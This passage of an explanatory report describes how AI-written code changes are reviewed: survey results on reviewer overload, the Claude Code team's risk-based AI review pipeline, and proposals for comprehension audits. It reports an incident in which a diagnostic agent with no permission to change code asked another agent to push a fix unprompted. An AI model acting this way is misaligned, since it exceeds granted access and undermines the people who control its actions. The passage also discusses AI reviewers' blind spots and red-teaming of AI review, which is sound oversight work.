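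More respondents said that descriptions lacking necessary context had become less common (47%) than said they had become more common (20%), probably because AI can write a description in seconds. But 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify their own changes, while 26% said this happened less often.

82% of respondents had used AI for reviewing, and most of those asked thought it had made their reviews better and faster. But greater use of AI review, or greater exposure to it, was not associated with less difficulty keeping up on any of four measures. People who had used it reported slightly more difficulty. Newman and colleagues think that overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI, and one interviewee had built a review agent for that reason. The tools may therefore still be useful, but the result doesn't support the hope that they will solve the problem of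 volume.

The survey also asked which strategies, apart from AI review, had helped most. Each person could choose two:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
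| Have managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready, for example with a working build, before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

Blocking oversized changes came well below the leading strategies, but far fewer people had seen it in use, so the survey may understate its value. The survey collected opinions about what helps, and only 9% of the people invited responded. Newman and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the strategies helped reviewers find more defects.

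The most popular strategy makes sense in light of the company that doubled its output. If authors read an agent's change and remove the obvious faults before submitting it, reviewers have less to do, and the authors are more likely to be able to answer questions about it. Reading also takes time, which slows the flow of new changes. Authors have a reason to skip this step when a target counts only merged pull requests, but reviewers can counter that by refusing to start until the step is done.

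## How Anthropic's Claude Code team reviews agent-written changes

When reviewers can't keep up, a company can decide in advance which changes people must read. The Anthropic team that builds Claude Code does this with software that estimates how risky each change is. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, and AI now does most of the reviewing.

### Merges across the company

In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) quotes the company's figures for merged changes to its main codebase, which are an average of about 2,500 a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure may be a peak, because Anthropic's chart, as Willison describes it, shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September. The daily number of merged changes was therefore about seven times the May average in early September and about twelve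 times on the busiest day.

Even the lower number of changes is far more than people could read. At ten minutes each, reviewing 17,000 changes would take about 2,800 hours, a full working day for some 350 reviewers.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Lunt, 2026) reports that merged pull requests in Claude Code's own repository more than doubled between June and September. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each request, how many comments they write and how long the request waits for them.

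### From the author's computer to users

A typical change to Claude Code goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before submission | Claude runs the tests and builds the program, then a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first agent's conversation |
| Required tests | Automatic checks cover style, behaviour on each platform and packaging, and any failure blocks the merge |
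| AI review | Several agents look for bugs at once, and others vote on whether each finding is real |
| Security review | A separate AI pass looks for security holes |
| Human approval | A classifier requires approval from no person, one or two |
| Merge queue | The checks run again with the change added to the latest shared code |
| Release | Anthropic's staff use the feature first, then users of the newest version, then everyone else |
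| After release | The author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can switch the feature off or revert the change |

An open finding from either AI review blocks the merge, but the change's author doesn't always have to resolve it personally. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026), by one of the team's writers, explains that an agent often fixes what a reviewer found before the author gets back.

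In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI coding, describes a pull request that two agents took through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The AI reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer spent most of its effort on code that was there before the change.

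Reviewing code outside the diff can be valuable. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a review of encryption code at TrueNAS, a maker of storage software, which found that an old bug in neighbouring code was silently erasing stored encryption keys. But if every round of review can raise problems in old code, a small change may never be finished.

The team took more than six months to hand this much of its code review over to AI. Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, described the process in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). At first, people reviewed every change. They stopped reviewing changes to particular files once AI review seemed to catch every issue in them. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to a collection of test cases for the AI reviewer. According to paddo, the team drops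 any update to the reviewer that doesn't raise its score on those cases.

### Human attention by risk instead of size

The classifier sets how many people must approve each change based on its contents, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Changes to some parts of the program always need a person's approval, including billing, the updater that installs new versions on users' computers, and the files that control the tests. The instructions that Claude Code gives the model have an owner who must approve every edit.

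A rule of this kind treats the online shop's changes very differently from a line limit. The last column here is only a guess at what a sensible classifier would decide:

| Hypothetical change | Lines | Within a 500-line limit? | People required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a function in 500 places | 1,000 | No | None or one |
| Reword the help pages | 300 | Yes | None |
| Alter how the shop calculates refunds | 2 | Yes | Two |

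Anthropic reports a real case similar to the refund example, in which a one-line change to one of its services looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in. The AI reviewer marked the change as critical, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem.

The classifier could mistake a risky change for a safe one. If it relied on the description, it would label the bank's 40-file logging replacement safe, despite the misplaced balance check. A fixed rule that a person must review every edit to `withdrawals.py` would flag the change more reliably, although the reviewer would still have to notice the moved line. Sorting by risk also doesn't reduce how much a person has to read before approving a risky 2,000-line change, so there is still reason to keep such changes short.

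Anthropic has some protection against misjudged risk. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy security chief, writes that people check a sample of automatic approvals, weighted towards risky changes. New AI reviewers can only post comments until they are trusted, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. This test resembles experiments in which researchers plant defects, and it could produce a true detection rate.

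Clinton also describes an incident that a human check stopped. After a model upgrade, an agent that could diagnose faults but not change code asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix, though nobody had told it to. Anthropic now limits what agents can reach through other agents as well as what they can do themselves.

Other companies also base approval on risk. Meta's RADAR system classifies each diff, according to *RADAR at Meta* (2026). Clinton reports that Intercom, which makes customer-service software, automatically approves 19% of its pull requests, and that its releases doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. Intercom's tests and release process may have contributed as much to those results as the automatic approvals did.

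### Why fewer reverts could still mean more failures

The Claude Code team's merges more than doubled, while the share it reverted fell by over 40%. This is good evidence that having machines read the changes instead of people did not cause quality to collapse. But the number of reverts may still have risen, because with twice as many merges, it falls only if the rate drops by more than half.

Agents also make quick corrections take very little effort. If the team now prefers merging a correction or switching off a broken feature rather than reverting the change, the revert rate would fall even if the number of faults stayed the same.

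Some of the improvement may also have come from better models. Anthropic publicly released Fable 5 in June, Opus 5 in July and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so Claude was probably writing better code by the end of the period. To separate the two effects, the team would have to run the old process on some of the new code.

Clinton gives a more direct measure of what AI review catches. The automated checks that Anthropic uses now would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website. The detection rate for ordinary bugs is probably higher, since every bug in this sample had already slipped through once. But the checks would still miss about two-thirds of the bugs that mattered most. Wu's remark that AI review was catching "100% of the issues" in some files can only refer to issues that somebody eventually noticed.

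### When every reviewer is the same model

Claude is the main author of the team's code and also does all of the AI review. paddo considers this the process's biggest weakness, because copies of one model may share a blind spot. If five reviewers each independently miss a certain fault one time in five, all five will miss it in about one in 3,000 changes that contain it (0.2^5). If they all misunderstand the code in the same way, all five will still miss it one time in five.

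Clinton disagrees, at least about Anthropic's wider process. He writes that review agents with narrow, separate tasks don't share biases and blind spots. Giving one agent the database code and another the login code makes them look at different things, but it can't help if the model misunderstands how the login code works.

Voting doesn't solve this problem. The voters judge only the bugs that another agent has reported, so they can discard false alarms but can't add missed bugs.

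paddo's own practice is to have a model from another company review a change after Claude has. In five weeks of logs, this happened 51 times. The second model found at least one genuine bug in 45 of those reviews and a serious one in 29. One of the serious bugs would have counted a customer's refund twice after a payment request timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

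These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. The 29 reviews covered only about ten changes, and 12 of them came from a single large pull request. Some of the bugs entered the code after Claude's review. Claude also decided which findings were genuine. Most importantly, the logs don't show what a second review by Claude would have found, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much from reviewing the code again.

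paddo's tests of how models write code provide better evidence for shared blind spots. One version of Claude failed the same two tests in all four attempts at a task, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. A team could easily check whether the models also miss different bugs when reviewing code by giving both of them old changes with known bugs.

### Whether AI reviewers miss more in large changes

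Anthropic's review system assigns more agents to larger changes. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Because AI reviewers don't get bored and larger changes get more of them, one might expect the system to avoid the problems that people have with long diffs.

In March 2026 Anthropic published what the system finds in its own pull requests:

| Size of pull request | Share with findings | Average number of findings |
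|---|---|---|
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |

Large changes get more findings than small ones, but fewer per line. Small changes average fewer than 50 lines, so they have more than 10 findings per 1,000 lines. Large changes average more than 1,000 lines, so they have fewer than 7.5 per 1,000, or under 4 if they average 2,000 lines.

This is the same pattern as in the Cisco study, and it could have the same explanations. Lack of time is the most likely explanation for human reviewers but is less convincing for agents, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the number of agents grows as fast as the number of lines.

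Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is far better than CodeRabbit's record in open-source projects, where developers rejected over half of the comments they answered. But engineers may have ignored some incorrect findings without marking them, and the rate doesn't measure missed bugs. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug in each change could also score under 1%.

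Finding out whether AI reviewers miss more defects in large changes requires planting the same defects in short and long diffs and counting how many the reviewer finds, as Baum and colleagues did with people. Until someone runs this test, a team has no good reason to assume that using an AI reviewer makes the size of a change irrelevant.

### What happens to shared knowledge

Wang and colleagues recognise that review is also meant to spread understanding of the code through the team. An AI reviewer can find a bug in the refund calculation without any colleague learning how refunds work.

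InfoQ reports the team's view that nobody has or needs a complete mental model of Claude Code. *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026), a commentary on that report, summarizes the alternative as asking the model to explain whichever part you need at the time. Shihipar said an author might also prepare a document that explains a complicated pull request to reviewers. The team still holds people responsible under the principle "You land it, you own it".

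Even before AI, no single person knew all of a large program, and an explanation from Claude on request may be more accurate than a colleague's memory of code from two years ago. But claudenews objects that Claude both writes the code and explains it, so a team needs some way to notice when a confident explanation is wrong. People also have to know what to ask. In GitHub's product search, a developer who didn't suspect that prices had changed to cents would have had no reason to ask about them.

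Some people at the leading labs already read very little code. Wu said the Claude Code team is trying to reach a point where people don't need to be in the loop, though code owners still review the most critical changes by hand. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote as a warning that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that people there increasingly depend on the models even to see what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. These are individual accounts, not company policy.

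Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote both researchers but make the opposing case in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and that AI review can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that the review is adequate. They are mainly concerned about AI research itself, where a flaw in the code that trains a model can end up in the model and may be hard to detect and expensive to remove.

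They also cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well and were worse at debugging. Experienced engineers working on their own product may be less affected.

### Human review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues examined whether people are paying less attention, using 2,135 GitHub repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

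The share of merged pull requests reviewed by a person hardly changed overall, staying near 80% for those with no sign of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. But for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, the share fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30% by 2026.

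In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments for every 1,000 changed lines in the requests they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for requests with no sign of AI use and 36% for requests with some sign of it. People still reviewed most changes but left fewer comments per line, much as at the company that doubled its output.

The decline in comments per line may reflect growth in the code rather than less effort by reviewers. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the spring of 2026 as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate of comments per line would have fallen to about 36% of its old level, which is close to the actual decline. The figures for code growth and comments cover different groups of people, so the match is partly luck.

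The line counts also include generated files, which need few comments. Some of the code counted as not AI-written surely was, because some tools leave no trace and some projects erase the traces when they merge. By the end, the researchers could identify AI use in only about 17% of pull requests, a figure they treat as a minimum.

Bodkin and colleagues justify using review activity as a warning sign by citing McIntosh's finding that thin review predicts defects after release. Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis and could not confirm that link. The comment rate is therefore better evidence of how thinly reviewers are spread than of how many defects they miss.

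### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a lab trains its models. The work could span hundreds of pull requests. After studying it, the auditors would summon the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of up to about 90 minutes, similar to an oral thesis exam.

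The staff would have to explain how the work is designed, how the code behaves, how it can fail and why they made the main decisions. They could use AI to find and display a file but not to produce an answer. No individual would have to know everything, but at least one person would have to be able to answer each important question. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the field knows too little about that.

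The result would be a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the lab would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the staff could show that they understood it. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

The paper gives an invented example of what such a meeting might reveal. A team has built a system, mostly with coding agents, that tries out versions of a model and automatically passes on the one with the best overall score. The tests pass and a person has reviewed every pull request. An auditor asks what happens to a trial that stops early, and the team's leader says the system leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the system fills in each missing score with the median of the completed trials. A version that never finished its safety test could therefore win. Nobody at the meeting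 knows whether that has happened, and the team fails.

Nobody had asked the question in months of normal development. Once someone did, the answer took a moment to find, and Claude could probably have found it as quickly. Explanations on request would have worked here if anyone had asked for them. An audit forces people to ask, and knowing that one might happen gives them a reason to ask earlier.

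Auditors can detect a widespread problem by checking a random sample. If staff would fail a quarter of all possible audits, 17 chosen at random have a 99% chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If they would fail only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

No lab has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits over three months would take about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from staff, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. They acknowledge that if everyone passed, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy. Auditors could reduce that doubt by including a few teams that had only just inherited their code, which should do worse.
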